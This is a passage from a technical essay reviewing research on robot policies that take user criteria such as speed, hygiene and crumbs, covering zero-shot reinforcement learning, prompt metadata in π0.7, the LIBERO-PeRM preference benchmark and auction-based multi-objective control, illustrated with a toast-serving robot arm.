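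In one demonstration, Jeen deleted every leftward movement from a dataset of a point moving through a maze and trained agents to reach two goals. After a million training steps, the plain forward-backward agent couldn't complete either task. A conservative version, which lowers the estimated value of actions that don't appear in the data, completed both. In a related test, the plain method's predicted values rose as the dataset became smaller or poorer, even though the policies performed badly.

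A conservative method would suit a later request for less mess if some of the stored attempts were tidy, and it might even combine the tidy parts of several. If every attempt left crumbs, the method would make the request harder to meet, because it lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the data, and sweeping up would be one of them.

Adding the missing behaviour afterwards is also difficult. Jeen took models trained on a small, poor dataset and continued their training on a better one. After 250,000 learning steps, they were no better than models trained from scratch on the better data. Letting the models collect 250,000 new transitions didn't reliably improve them. With these methods, fixing a gap in the data may require retraining the whole system.

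### Rewards that share a label

A reward can assign a different number to every situation, but $z$ has a fixed length. Ollivier notes that some rewards must therefore share the same $z$, and the policy can't treat them differently.

Suppose each summary in the toast system has only two numbers, and $B$ gives the tray and the bare table the same summary. A reward of −2 for the bare table then has the same $z$ as a reward of −1 for the tray and −1 for the bare table. Under the second reward, the direct route earns 8.1 − 1.9 = 6.2, while moving the plate first earns 7.29 − 2.71 = 4.58. The robot therefore carries the toast straight over the table, although the user asked it not to and the judge scored every transition correctly.

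Ollivier proves that the best policy for a given $z$ is optimal for the average of all the rewards that share it, so which rewards should share a $z$ depends on which ones are likely to come up. He shows how to train the summaries directly for good average performance under several broad assumptions about future rewards. The rewards may be independent from one situation to the next, like white noise, change gradually over time, be concentrated in a few scattered places, or follow a mixture of these patterns.

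Successor features implicitly rely on the white-noise assumption. This is an odd model of household preferences, since a table that is untidy in one frame is nearly always untidy in the next. A reward that changes gradually seems more realistic for tidiness, and scattered rewards seem more realistic for a request to put something in a particular place. But Ollivier's assumptions are deliberately uninformative, and nobody knows the real distribution of what people will ask for.

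Longer labels reduce the compression but make the networks harder to train. Di Ventura and colleagues measured this trade-off in a small simulated building with 104 positions. With longer labels, the successor features could represent every reward exactly, and the forward-backward method factorised the visit counts more accurately. But it also became harder to fit networks that have to cover many rewards, so the fitting error grew, and no method had a clear advantage in total error. MORL-FB's score on the hopper followed a similar pattern, rising from 2,210 to 2,360 as $z$ grew from 50 numbers to 150, then falling to 2,010 at 300. Chen and colleagues suspect that the larger network needed more training.

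The fitting error also depends on the rewards used in training. Di Ventura and colleagues expect both universal successor features and forward-backward representations to do worse on rewards far from these. A method that can in theory represent any reward may still produce a poor policy for one unlike those used in training.

### A reward treated as certain

Zero-shot methods assume that the reward is fully specified when it arrives. Ollivier shows that their best policies therefore contain no randomness or exploration to allow for uncertainty about the reward.

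When a user asks for a "clean" job, a language model might assign a 60% chance that they mean hygiene, which requires using the spatula, and a 40% chance that they mean keeping crumbs off the table. The natural way to summarize this is a reward with those weights, and the policy then optimizes the mixture. That works if the arm can use the spatula and avoid crumbs in the same attempt. If using the spatula scatters crumbs, the policy settles on a compromise or on the likelier meaning. It has no incentive to try something and watch the user's reaction, because the weights are fixed and the reaction wouldn't change them.

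### The distance to a kitchen arm

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, 11 numbers describe the hopper's state and 3 describe its action. For their most complex robot, a simulated humanoid, the counts are 376 and 17. The simulator reports these numbers exactly, whereas the toast robot relies on two cameras, and its gripper can block their view of the object it is handling.

Jeen tested how incomplete observations affect a forward-backward system by adding noise to the observations of a simulated walking robot. Noise in the input to $B$ made the system misidentify the task, and noise in the input to $F$ and the policy made it misidentify the robot's situation. His remedy gives the networks a memory of recent observations and actions. Memory could help with a cup that has just moved behind the gripper, but it can't recover crumbs that were too small for the camera to detect. And if $B$ gives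 the same summary to a clean table and a messy one, $z$ can't encode the difference, however accurate the judge is.

Some researchers hope that zero-shot methods will lead to "behavioural foundation models", general controllers comparable to the large pretrained models used for text. Tirinzoni and colleagues applied the idea to a humanoid in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025). Others have used successor features for robot navigation or learned them from images. Handling objects is harder because the relevant state includes the objects, such as toast, a plate and crumbs, as well as the robot's body.

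The amount of data required is another obstacle. MORL-FB used three million steps for each simulated robot, which takes about 16 hours on one graphics card at the speed Chen and colleagues report. A real arm making ten movements a second would need 83 hours of continuous operation to take as many steps. Each of the toast project's 276 attempts would have had to last 18 minutes to provide that much data.

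## How can a policy accept a list of criteria that grows and shrinks?

A change in the number of criteria can cause trouble even when the policy was trained on every criterion. Suppose a kitchen robot was trained on seven criteria. On a weekday its owner cares only about speed, but before a dinner party they want to set speed, hygiene, noise, plating and crumbs. A policy that takes weights or target scores directly has to accept one number on the weekday and five before the party. The zero-shot methods of the previous section avoid this problem because they compress any reward into a label of the same length.

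### Inputs of fixed length and inputs made of text

A network that takes five weights usually starts by multiplying each weight $w_j$ by its own list of numbers $c_j$ and adding the results:

$$h = w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2 + \dots + w_5 c_5 + b$$

Training adjusts the lists $c_1$ to $c_5$ and the constant $b$, so a sixth weight has no list to multiply. Designers could reserve a place for a sixth criterion and keep its weight $w_6$ at zero during training, but then $w_6 c_6$ is zero whatever $c_6$ contains, so training never gives $c_6$ useful values. A user who later sets $w_6$ to 0.4 adds a random disturbance to the network if $c_6$ started out random, and changes nothing if it started at zero.

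A text prompt can list more or fewer criteria without any change to the network. The network turns each piece of text into a fixed-length list of numbers, applies the same weights to every piece, and combines the results in a weighted average. Adding a criterion only adds a few more pieces to the average.

The extra phrase may still have no effect or the wrong effect. Every toast prompt in Torne and colleagues' system contains the same five axis names, so the names carry no information during training. If their order never changes, the policy can do equally well by ignoring the names and learning that the second number means smoothness and the third means damage. When a user leaves out smoothness, the damage score becomes the second number, and such a policy may treat it as the smoothness score.

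A policy can also learn to ignore text when the images alone are enough to predict the robot's next action. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) point out in *π0.7* that if the training data always shows a robot doing the same thing in a given scene, the model often copies that behaviour whatever the instruction. In their data, robots clearing a table always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. When the researchers asked for the reverse, their earlier models struggled and the new one did much better.

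### Leaving out parts of the prompt during training

The robotics company Physical Intelligence announced π0.7, a VLA with about 5 billion parameters, in April 2026. Its training data includes clumsy demonstrations, failures and attempts by earlier models. According to Ai and colleagues, a policy trained on such a mixture without further labels would average the different ways of doing a task and perform poorly. They therefore add "episode metadata" to the prompt, which describes how each attempt went:

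- *Speed* is the length of the attempt in time steps, in bins of 500. Anything from 1,750 to 2,250 steps becomes 2,000. Most of their robots take 50 steps a second, so a bin covers ten seconds, and a larger number means a slower attempt.
- *Quality* is a score from 1 to 5 that a person gives the whole attempt.
- *Mistake* is true or false for each segment of movement, depending on whether a person marked an error there, such as a failed grasp.

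An example prompt for peeling vegetables lists a speed of 8,000, a quality of 5 and no mistake. The prompt can also include the current step of the task, such as picking up the peeler, and images of what the scene should look like a few seconds later.

According to Physical Intelligence's own announcement, *π0.7* (2026), labeling a poor attempt as low quality or low speed makes it usable for training, where it would ordinarily risk teaching the model poor actions.

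Two experiments support this explanation. In the first, Ai and colleagues sorted human demonstrations of folding T-shirts and shorts by quality and speed. They trained models with and without metadata on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the demonstrations and on the full set. Performance kept improving as they added worse data if the models had metadata, but could fall if they didn't. In the second experiment, on laundry, espresso and box-building tasks, the full model beat a version without metadata on every task, and the gap was largest in successes per hour.

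These experiments compare models that had metadata with models that never had it. They show that the labels help a policy learn from uneven data, but not whether a user can supply some labels and omit others.

To allow for omissions, Ai and colleagues randomly leave out parts of the prompt in training. They remove all the metadata from 15% of examples, and also remove each of the three labels with a probability of 5%. If these removals are independent, the model receives the following prompts:

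| Metadata in the prompt | Share of training examples |
|---|---|
| Speed, quality and mistake | 72.9% |
| Speed and quality only | 3.8% |
| Speed only | 0.2% |
| None | 15.0% |

The other pairs and single labels have the same shares as the ones in the table. The model therefore gets some training on every subset, but it receives speed alone in only one example in 500.

The researchers tested the model with and without the images of future scenes, but at run time they always supply all three metadata labels. They set quality to 5 and mistake to false, and they choose a speed that only 15% of the recorded attempts at the task exceeded. They did not test how well the robot works when given only the speed label.

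The omissions do have another use. Because the same model can generate a movement with or without the metadata, the researchers can compare the two and exaggerate the difference, a technique called classifier-free guidance. In simplified form,

$$a = a_{\text{with}} + \beta\,(a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}}).$$

If the model would move the hand at 12 centimetres per second with the metadata and at 10 without it, a $\beta$ of 1.7 raises the speed to 15.4. Ai and colleagues use a $\beta$ between 1.3 and 2.2.

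Although a user can give π0.7 any subset of the metadata, the kinds of metadata are fixed. A person who wants fewer crumbs can ask for a quality of 5, which may help if the annotators marked down messy attempts. But that score also reflects everything else the annotators cared about, and the training prompts have no separate field for crumbs.

### What 32 subsets ask of training

Each of the toast policy's five axes can be present or absent, so a user could send 2⁵ = 32 different subsets. One subset is empty, five contain one axis, ten contain two, ten contain three, five contain four, and one contains all five.

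Supporting them wouldn't require new robot data or new labels. The reward model has already scored every attempt on all five axes, and the training program can hide a different selection each time it uses an attempt. But it has to hide axes often enough. With π0.7's removal rates, about five of the 960,000 examples in the toast policy's fine-tuning would contain speed alone. If the program instead picked how many axes to show, from zero to five with equal probability, and then picked which ones at random, about 32,000 examples would contain speed alone and 160,000 would still contain the full list.

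Letting prompts leave out axes only slightly increases the number of possible prompts, from about 116 million to about 131 million, because each axis gains one option, "absent", beside its 41 scores. The data also covers short prompts much better than prompts that score every axis, because a prompt with speed alone has only 41 possible scores.

The same movement also has to fit many prompts, which is harder. A fast, unhygienic attempt is an example for the prompts "fast", "unhygienic" and "fast and unhygienic", and the policy has to learn what each prompt implies about the criteria it leaves out.

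All 32 subsets still draw on the same five names. A larger pool might bring a policy closer to accepting an open list. The reward model could score each toast attempt on all 41 labels that annotators used, and each prompt could include a few of them at random. Because 41 labels have about 2.2 trillion subsets, the policy would have to learn to use an axis name whichever other names appear with it. Nobody has shown that this works for the toast robot, and 276 attempts may be too few, especially as many of the labels are synonyms.

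### What an omitted criterion means

A user who doesn't mention hygiene may be happy with average hygiene or may not care about it at all. A policy can respond differently in each case.

Suppose there are 100 toast attempts. Fifty use the spatula and score 1 for hygiene, while the other fifty use bare gripper fingers and score −1, so the average hygiene score is 0. Twenty of the attempts are fast, and 16 of those use the fingers. A user now asks for a fast attempt.

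If the prompt *omits* hygiene, a policy trained with omissions imitates the fast attempts in the proportions found in its training data, so it uses its fingers about 80% of the time. If the user asks for *average* hygiene by entering 0, the policy has no example of what to do, because no attempt has earned that score. If the user *doesn't care* about hygiene, the robot should always use whichever tool is faster. The user can express this to a policy that takes weights by setting the hygiene weight to zero, but no target score has that meaning.

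In general, a policy that has learned to cope with a missing score $r_2$ approximates

$$\pi(a \mid s, r_1) = \sum_{r_2} p(r_2 \mid s, r_1)\,\pi(a \mid s, r_1, r_2).$$

When the user supplies a score $r_1$ but not $r_2$, the policy mixes the behaviours for every possible value of $r_2$ in the proportions found in the data for that $r_1$ and the robot's situation $s$. These proportions can change during an attempt. For example, once the gripper has picked up the spatula, nearly all the matching examples are hygienic.

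An omission can therefore lower standards without anyone asking for it. A π0.7 user who gave only a speed would presumably get the quality typical of attempts at that speed, including some failures. Ai and colleagues avoid this by always asking for the highest quality. Such a default makes sense when everyone prefers one end of the scale. For an axis such as the formality of a table setting, neither end is better, so any default may be wrong for some users. (A later section discusses side effects on criteria that nobody mentioned.)

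A policy that saw every criterion in every training example hasn't learned what to do when one is missing. If its input is a list of numbers, the user has to put something in every position. Zero is the obvious choice, but it means "average" for standardised scores and "do not care" for weights. If the input is text, the user can delete a phrase, but the shorter prompt is unlike anything in training. The robot may carry on normally, respond less to the remaining criteria or confuse one criterion with another.

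### Rewarding only the criteria that a user names

The reward can define what it means when a user leaves out a criterion. *Multi-Objective Instruction-Aware Representation Learning in Procedural Content Generation Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) does this for a program that designs game levels. The program edits a 16-by-16 grid of tiles, each of which is empty, a wall or a bat. Users can specify five objectives in a sentence: the number of separate regions, the length of the longest path, the number of walls, the number of bats, and the side of the map where the bats gather.

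A language model turns the sentence into a list of numbers, and a second network divides this list into five parts, one for each objective. A classifier estimates the probability that the sentence mentions each objective, and the system multiplies each part by its probability. For "a long path with few bats", the parts for path length and number of bats should stay almost unchanged, while the other three should shrink almost to zero. The training reward is a weighted sum over only the objectives that the sentence names. Since this sentence doesn't mention walls, the reward has no term for them, and the program may add as many as a long path requires.

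Kim and colleagues wrote 80 sentences with one objective and 1,280 with two. They report that users' control over the result improved by an average of 13.2% on instructions with several objectives. They also tested subsets of the combinations used in training, some of which had three objectives, and report that the system generalises to subsets it hadn't received before.

The result makes it plausible that a policy can learn objectives in some groupings and respond to them in others. But the classifier has only five outputs, and a request for a symmetrical map would match none of them. It could also miss an objective the user did name. If it gives that objective a probability of 0.05, that objective's part of the input almost disappears, and the user gets no warning. Mistakes are also less serious in this setting, because a level with too many walls harms nobody, while a robot trained with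 the same reward would be free to use its fingers whenever someone asked for fast toast.

### One policy for tasks with two and three objectives

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, trained a single policy on simulated robots whose tasks have different numbers of objectives. Their data covers six tasks for walking, hopping and swimming robots. Five of the tasks have two objectives, and the sixth, a version of the hopper task, has three.

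The robots' states also differ in length, with 8 numbers for the swimmer and 27 for the four-legged ant. To use one network for all the robots, Yang and colleagues fill the shorter lists with zeros and use masks to exclude this padding from the training penalty. The masks they describe cover states, actions and time steps, but don't mark which objectives a task has. Marking the objectives would let the network distinguish an absent objective from one with a weight of zero.

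The two hopper tasks show that this distinction could matter. Both use 11 numbers for the state and 3 for the action, so the policy can't tell them apart by the robot's body. When the researchers trained on several tasks together, the two-objective hopper matched the requested trade-offs poorly, which they attribute mainly to conflicts with the three-objective version. This is plausible, but the conflicts could come from the number of objectives or from other differences between the tasks.

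Yang and colleagues tested transfer by training a policy on five tasks and then adapting it to the sixth with 1,000 training steps. The adapted policy consistently did better than one trained from scratch for the same number of steps. When the sixth task was the three-objective hopper, the policy had previously trained only on tasks with two objectives. This is the closest the experiments come to a growing list of criteria, but the policy needed further training on data from the new task, scored on all three objectives. Yang and colleagues also note that they haven't separated the benefit of learning about trade-offs from the general benefit of training on other robots' movements.

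Their policy also accepts preferences as text, but a test shows that a policy can accept a sentence and gain little from it. Fixed templates turn the numerical weights into phrases such as "strongly prioritize speed over energy efficiency", so the text adds no new information. The performance score is the size of the region of outcomes that the policy's trade-offs match or beat. Removing the text changed this score by less than 1% on five of the six tasks. On the sixth, the three-objective hopper, the score fell from 3.70 to 3.53 without the text and to 3.21 without the numerical weights.

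### Separate policies that bid for control

Another design avoids the long input by giving each objective its own policy. In *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives*, Shabadi and Mallik (2026) consider a robot that feeds cats in a shelter. Hungry cats appear at any time, wander about and leave if nobody feeds them. For each cat that appears, the system adds a copy of the same small policy, which tries to steer the robot to that cat. The system removes the copy when the cat leaves or has eaten.

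At regular intervals, every copy proposes an action and a bid. The highest bidder controls the robot until the next auction. A copy loses reward in proportion to its bid, so that it doesn't always bid the maximum. In one version only the winner loses reward, and in the other every bidder does.

The value of a bid depends on the copy's gain from control, which is its expected reward if it wins minus its expected reward if it loses. Suppose the copy for a cat that is about to leave would gain 0.8, and the copy for a patient cat would gain 0.1. Bids are whole numbers from 0 to 10, each unit costs 0.1, and only the winner pays. The patient cat's copy has no reason to bid above 1. The other copy can bid 2, pay 0.2 and come out 0.6 ahead. Shabadi and Mallik prove that the copy with the largest gain wins in any equilibrium without randomised bids, as long as its gain exceeds the second-largest by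 more than the cost of one unit and the maximum bid costs more than any copy could gain. If there are at least three bidders and all of them pay, the equilibrium bids are random. The copy with the largest gain, $G_1$, then wins with probability $1 - G_2/(2G_1)$, where $G_2$ is the second-largest gain. For gains of 0.8 and 0.1, this is about 94%.

A copy also needs to take account of the other cats, however many there are. The network turns each cat's details into a list $h_j$ and combines the lists in a weighted average:

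$$h = \sum_j \alpha_j h_j, \qquad \sum_j \alpha_j = 1$$

The average has the same length for 3 cats as for 14. Averaging can lose some information about how many cats there are, since several cats with identical lists give the same average as one.

The researchers trained with 8 cats on a grid of 30 by 30 squares. The score is the number of cats fed minus the number that left hungry, averaged over ten training runs:

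| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Auction, every bidder pays | 72.5 |
| Auction, only the winner pays | 49.4 |
| Separate policies with learned urgency scores | −10.3 |
| One policy for all cats, best of three reward designs | −14.2 |

The system still worked well with up to 14 cats, without further training. The auction also did better than the alternatives in two Atari games, where each enemy ship had its own policy. The method that uses learned urgency scores also has separate policies, so the comparison with it suggests that the bidding itself helps.

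Shabadi and Mallik assume that all the objectives belong to one family, such as reaching a target. The fourteenth cat is another instance of a criterion the policy was already trained on. Keeping the floor clean would need a different policy, and the existing copies would not have been trained to bid against it. The rewards would also need a common scale, or the new policy could win the auction too often or too rarely. Even within one family, the auction can lead to poor choices. For example, the robot may cross the room for one urgent cat while several less urgent ones leave the opposite corner.

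Taking turns also works better for goals that a robot can reach one after another than for criteria that apply throughout a task. A robot can feed one cat and then another, but hygiene and speed both matter for the whole toast task. If the speed policy wins one auction and picks up the bread with bare fingers, the hygiene policy can't undo the contact by winning the next auction.

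## Do robots follow a criterion they are told about but were never trained on?

Since a VLA takes text as input, a user can add a new criterion to the prompt, as in "Put the toast on the plate and keep crumbs off the table." The VLM inside the policy has presumably learned something about crumbs from its pretraining. A benchmark from October 2026 tests similar requests in simulation.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-PeRM*, started from LIBERO, an existing set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. Their benchmark has 312 tasks and 37 preferences of three kinds:

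- *Motion preferences* (8) concern the arm's path and speed, such as "speed up", "move higher" or "keep away from stove".
- *Skill preferences* (14) concern how the arm carries out a step, such as gripping a mug by its handle or pushing an object instead of lifting it.
- *User profiles* (15) concern what the robot chooses, such as red objects, dairy products or the upper drawer for food.

The prompt states the task and then the preference. A preference is not meant to change the goal, so a mug that belongs on the left plate should end up there whether or not the robot grips the handle.

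Li and colleagues measure task success separately from preference satisfaction. Each attempt $n$ gets a label $d_n$ of 0, 1/4, 3/4 or 1 for how well it met the preference, and failed attempts count as zero:

$$\text{satisfaction} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}[\text{attempt } n \text{ succeeded}]\; d_n$$

A program computes speeds and distances from the trajectory, a vision-language model checks camera images for details such as where the gripper held the mug, and a log records which objects the robot handled. The researchers used trajectory statistics and human inspection to decide which measurements get which label.

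Interpreting a satisfaction score requires knowing the success rate. A policy that always succeeds at the task but scores only 1/4 on the preference each time gets 25%, and so does a policy that fails three out of four attempts and fully meets the preference in the other.

The benchmark includes only preferences that a program can measure, not ones that depend on subjective judgement. "Keep away from stove" qualifies because the simulator records the distance. A request to work tidily or considerately would be much harder to include.

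### Results without training on the preferences

Li and colleagues first tested six VLAs that had no training on their preference demonstrations. All figures are percentages.

| Policy | Success, no preference | Motion: success | Motion: satisfaction | Skill: success | Skill: satisfaction | Profile: both measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.6 | 97.5 | 24.4 | 100.0 | 25.0 | 19.1 |
| π0-fast | 86.9 | 80.0 | 27.6 | 73.1 | 18.3 | 17.7 |
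| GR00T-N1.6 | 88.3 | 90.0 | 20.7 | 76.9 | 11.5 | 9.8 |
| UniVLA | 80.8 | 90.0 | 10.2 | 71.8 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 91.2 | 70.0 | 7.3 | 64.1 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| SmolVLA | 60.0 | 16.7 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

π0.5, the model that Torne and colleagues fine-tuned for the toast task, completed nearly every task with a motion or skill preference, but its satisfaction was only about 25%. It would be natural to assume that every successful attempt got the lowest non-zero label. The arithmetic fits, since a quarter of 97.5 is 24.4 and a quarter of 100 is 25. The same ratio of exactly one quarter appears for π0-fast on skill preferences and SmolVLA on motion preferences, which would be a strange coincidence if the labels varied.

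But these averages don't prove it. The result would also be 25% if a quarter of the attempts had met the preference fully and the rest not at all, and Li and colleagues don't publish how often each label occurred. Successful attempts don't automatically get a label of 1/4. On skill preferences, OpenVLA-OFT's successful attempts averaged 0.05, so at least four fifths of them must have scored 0.

The results lack a baseline. A robot that always grips objects from the right satisfies "pick from right side" even if it ignores the words. To measure the effect of the request, the researchers would have to apply the same scoring rules to the attempts made without a preference, but they report only task success for those. Their conclusion that π0.5 completes the tasks while ignoring the preference is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it.

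The extra text seems to have made some policies less successful. OpenVLA-OFT's success fell from 91% without a preference to 70% with a motion preference, and SmolVLA's fell from 60% to 17%. Motion preferences change neither the scene nor the wording of the task, so the added sentence is the likely cause. It changed how these policies moved but didn't make them follow the preference.

The user profiles are less useful for distinguishing success from satisfaction, because the two measures are identical for all six policies. If the robot picks up a blue object for someone who prefers red, the benchmark apparently counts the whole task as failed.

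Li and colleagues also report an overall satisfaction of 37.9% for π0.5. That is higher than the figure for any of the three categories, so it can't be their average, and the separate figures are safer to rely on.

### What changes when the robot trains on the preferences

Low satisfaction wouldn't mean much if the arm were unable to perform the requested behaviour. Li and colleagues therefore fine-tuned π0.5 on demonstrations of the preferences, using a method called LoRA that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. They compared three kinds of training:

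| Training | Success, no preference | Success with preference | Satisfaction | Satisfaction, contextual prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference data only | not reported | 85% | 82% | 43% |
| Ordinary and preference data mixed | 91% | 85% | 84% | 70% |
| Ordinary data first, then preference data | 52% | 75% | 75% | 68% |
| Preference data only, tested in new layouts | not reported | 37% | 28% | not reported |

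After training on the preference data alone, the robot satisfied the preferences 82% of the time on familiar tasks and layouts. The arm can evidently perform most of these behaviours, so the earlier failures weren't due to the robot's body or the simulator.

In new layouts, satisfaction dropped to 28%, mainly because the robot failed the tasks. Among successful attempts, the average label fell from 0.97 to 0.76. If that average had stayed at 0.97, satisfaction would still have fallen to 36%.

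The order of training also matters. When the researchers trained the robot on ordinary tasks first and preferences second, it completed only 52% of tasks that came with no preference, compared with 91% after mixed training. Teaching a new preference to an already trained robot could therefore make it worse at ordinary tasks. But mixed training was less effective for motion preferences, with 67% success compared with 90% after training on preferences alone.

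The contextual prompts imply a preference instead of stating it. For example, one prompt says that a mug has just come out of the microwave and is too hot to touch, which implies that the robot should grip the handle. Mixed training raised satisfaction on these prompts from 43% to 70%. The robot had already trained on gripping mugs by the handle, so this is useful evidence only about new wording for a known criterion.

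Similar caution applies to Li and colleagues' tests of "preference-level generalization", because they change the task and the layout but keep a preference that the robot has trained on. For instance, a robot that has learned to move one object quickly must move another quickly in a new scene. Both success and satisfaction were much lower than in familiar scenes. Of their experiments, only the one without preference training tests preferences that are new to the policy, though π0.5's general pretraining may have included similar phrases.

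Two further experiments tested how well the robot recombines preferences. After training on preferences A and B separately, it satisfied both together 25% of the time. In the other experiment, it trained on A alone and on A and B together, and the researchers then asked for B alone. It completed 37.5% of the tasks but satisfied the preference 0% of the time. The training data contained the words and behaviour for B, but always alongside A. A user who wants only one part of a familiar combination may therefore not get it.

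The robot also did worse when requests conflicted. With two incompatible preferences, satisfaction fell from 63% to 48%, even though Li and colleagues gave credit for whichever preference the robot satisfied better. When a preference conflicted with the task itself, the robot followed the task in 33.3% of attempts, the preference in 29.2%, and neither in 37.5%. These percentages would fit 8, 7 and 9 out of 24 attempts, so they show no clear tendency to favour the task or the preference.

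### How much influence words have on a robot policy

The preferences may have failed because they were unfamiliar, or because text in general has little influence on these policies. The evidence is mixed.

*Reasoning as a Distribution* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found very little influence in a simulated task where a robot arm could validly choose either of two cubes. It compared two ways of telling the arm which cube to lift. The first was text, in the style of systems that write out their reasoning before acting. The second was a plan, a short list of numbers that represents the choice of cube but not the movement.

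A generator proposes plans, and a small classifier, trained to recognise which cube a plan leads to, steers the generator towards plans for the requested cube. The rest of the policy turns the plan into movement. Switching to the opposite command changed the outcome by 0.54 with plans and 0.02 with text, on a scale where 0 means no change.

The arm grasped a cube in 50% of attempts with text commands and 33% with plans, but with text its choice of cube had almost nothing to do with the command. Both kinds of command went to the same movement network, though, and the text may have been a poor fit for it. When Cercola and colleagues added a trainable connection for the text to make the comparison fairer, the arm stopped grasping altogether, so that test couldn't show whether a poor fit explained the result.

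In a separate comparison, the researchers applied the same kind of guidance directly to the policy's movements. Guiding the plan more strongly raised the share of attempts that followed the request from 0.48 to 0.94, while guiding the movements did not reliably improve it. They suggest that the choice is explicit in the plan but spread over many joints and moments in the movement.

Training on more detailed labels can give text instructions more influence over what a robot does. Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, point out that robot data contains far more behaviour than its labels describe. A robot that learns to wipe a table with the towel on the left also learns to move left and grasp a towel, but a user can't ask for those actions separately if the training data has only a single label for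 the whole task.

They used several existing models to break recorded attempts into steps and write commands for each one. This expanded 38,000 task labels into 206,000 subtasks and nearly 2 million commands. Some commands name a whole task, a subtask or a single motion, such as "move left". Others give image coordinates for the gripper's path or an object, and some combine these styles. During training, the commands replace the usual task labels, so the policy learns to respond to all of them.

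In real-robot experiments, Chen and colleagues found that different tasks needed different styles of command, and that a policy given well-chosen commands did substantially better than one trained on ordinary labels. Such commands could help a robot meet some new criteria. For example, to keep crumbs off the table, a VLM could direct the gripper along a path that keeps the toast over the tray until it reaches the plate. But someone or something still has to work out that path, and there is no obvious way to use these command styles to request quieter movement along it.

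### Searching for wording that works

Even without new training data, better wording can improve a policy's performance. Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026), in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, kept the VLA's weights fixed and trained a separate model to write its instructions. Two instructions with the same meaning can make a VLA behave very differently, so the researchers had to find out by trial which ones worked:

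1. A VLM describes what the robot is doing in 50 videos of each task, and a smaller model learns to write similar descriptions as instructions.
2. A language model rewrites each sequence of instructions in 16 ways. The robot tries them, and the instruction model trains on the sequences that improve success the most.
3. A predictor learns to judge from the first camera image whether new instructions will help. If the predicted benefit is too small, the robot uses the original instruction.

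In familiar environments, this improved on the original instructions by 24.7% in simulation and 65.0% on a real arm. It also raised the success rate of a different VLA, MolmoAct2, at sorting cubes on a real arm from 40% to 77%, over 30 attempts each.

The third step matters because rewriting can also make a robot perform worse. When the system was allowed to rewrite the instruction whenever the predicted benefit was positive, it did so in 39% of the simulated cases where rewriting was harmful. A stricter threshold, set on separate test cases, reduced this to 9%. Average success with that threshold was 76%, compared with 71% when the system always rewrote. Jeong and colleagues can guarantee a low rate of harmful rewriting only in situations similar to those they used to set the threshold.

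All these gains are in task success. The search could in principle use a different measure, such as a reward model's score for crumbs, to find instructions that make the robot leave fewer of them. But each candidate instruction would need several attempts on the robot, and an unreliable reward model would select the wrong ones. The search also can't produce behaviour outside the policy's support. Jeong and colleagues give the example of a pick-and-place robot that is asked to pour from a cup.

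### Why the training data can make words redundant

Text has little to teach a policy when the scene already determines what the robot will do, as the developers of π0.7 observed about their earlier models. Cercola and colleagues measured the same effect for plans. They trained a small network to predict the robot's choice from the scene and the instruction, without the plan, and defined redundancy as

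$$\tilde{R} = 1 - \frac{H(y \mid c)}{\ln m}.$$

Here $y$ is the choice, $c$ is the information the policy already has, $m$ is the number of options, and $H$ is the average negative log probability that the network gave to the correct choice. With two equally likely options, $H$ is $\ln 2$ and the redundancy is 0. If the policy's other inputs always determine the choice, $H$ is 0 and the redundancy is 1.

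In one experiment on LIBERO, the demonstrations mostly followed the robot's habits. Redundancy was 0.47, about the level expected when the scene makes one of two options 88% likely. Changing the plan had a weak effect on the robot's choice, 0.19 on the same scale as before. When pairs showing both choices in the same scene replaced the habitual demonstrations, redundancy fell to 0 and the effect rose to 0.65.

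This experiment varied plans rather than sentences, but the same reasoning should apply to text. Li and colleagues found something similar. Their robot learned preferences better when they added demonstrations without a preference in the same layouts as those with one, probably because the robot could no longer tell from the scene which behaviour to use.

Varied demonstrations may therefore make a policy more responsive to the requests in its training data. Neither experiment tested whether they also help with unfamiliar requests.

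Cercola and colleagues got a robot to meet one new criterion by using scores instead of words. In a simulated task, the arm had to put three objects in their places, and the demonstrations included all six possible orders equally often. After training, the researchers added a preference for the order with the shortest total path. A small network learned to score orders from the robot's own attempts, and the system favoured plans with high scores. This greatly reduced the extra distance, while a control with shuffled scores gave no improvement. The plan generator could already produce all six orders, so the robot only had to choose among them.

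### How to test a held-out criterion

A sound experiment would hold out one criterion and change as little else as possible. For the toast robot, researchers could remove every mention of hygiene from the policy's prompts, including related words such as "clean". They would keep the attempts, some of which use the spatula and some the gripper fingers. The robot would then have examples of both behaviours but no label connecting either to hygiene.

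The researchers would run this policy from the same starting positions with different additions to the prompt:

| Addition to the prompt | Purpose |
|---|---|
| None | Measure how hygienic the robot is by default |
| A request for hygiene | See whether hygiene improves on the default |
| A request to use bare fingers | See whether the opposite request has the opposite effect |
| An irrelevant sentence of similar length | See whether extra text alone changes the behaviour |
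| A request for speed | Check that the policy still responds to a trained axis |

People who don't know which request the robot received should then score the videos for hygiene, speed and success. They should score speed because an unfamiliar request might only slow the robot down, and slower attempts might look more careful.

The test proposed earlier for the reward model, with hygiene held out, can use the same videos. If the reward model agrees with people 90% of the time but the robot uses its fingers as often as before, only the reward model has generalized to the new criterion. If the robot switches to the spatula but the reward model's scores are no better than chance, an automatic evaluation based on those scores would miss the improvement.

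Testing a single criterion wouldn't be enough, because a policy could follow one and fail on another. In the toast task, hygiene depends largely on one visible choice, whereas smoothness depends on the whole movement. Researchers could also repeat the test without the spatula attempts to see what happens when the data lacks the behaviour as well as the label.

### Measuring the response to a request

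For criteria that come in degrees, the test can measure whether asking for more produces more. de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, define the controllability of objective $d$ as

$$\mathrm{CO}^d = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}\big[f^d(\mathbf{w}, \mathbf{v}_{\mathbf{w}})\big],$$

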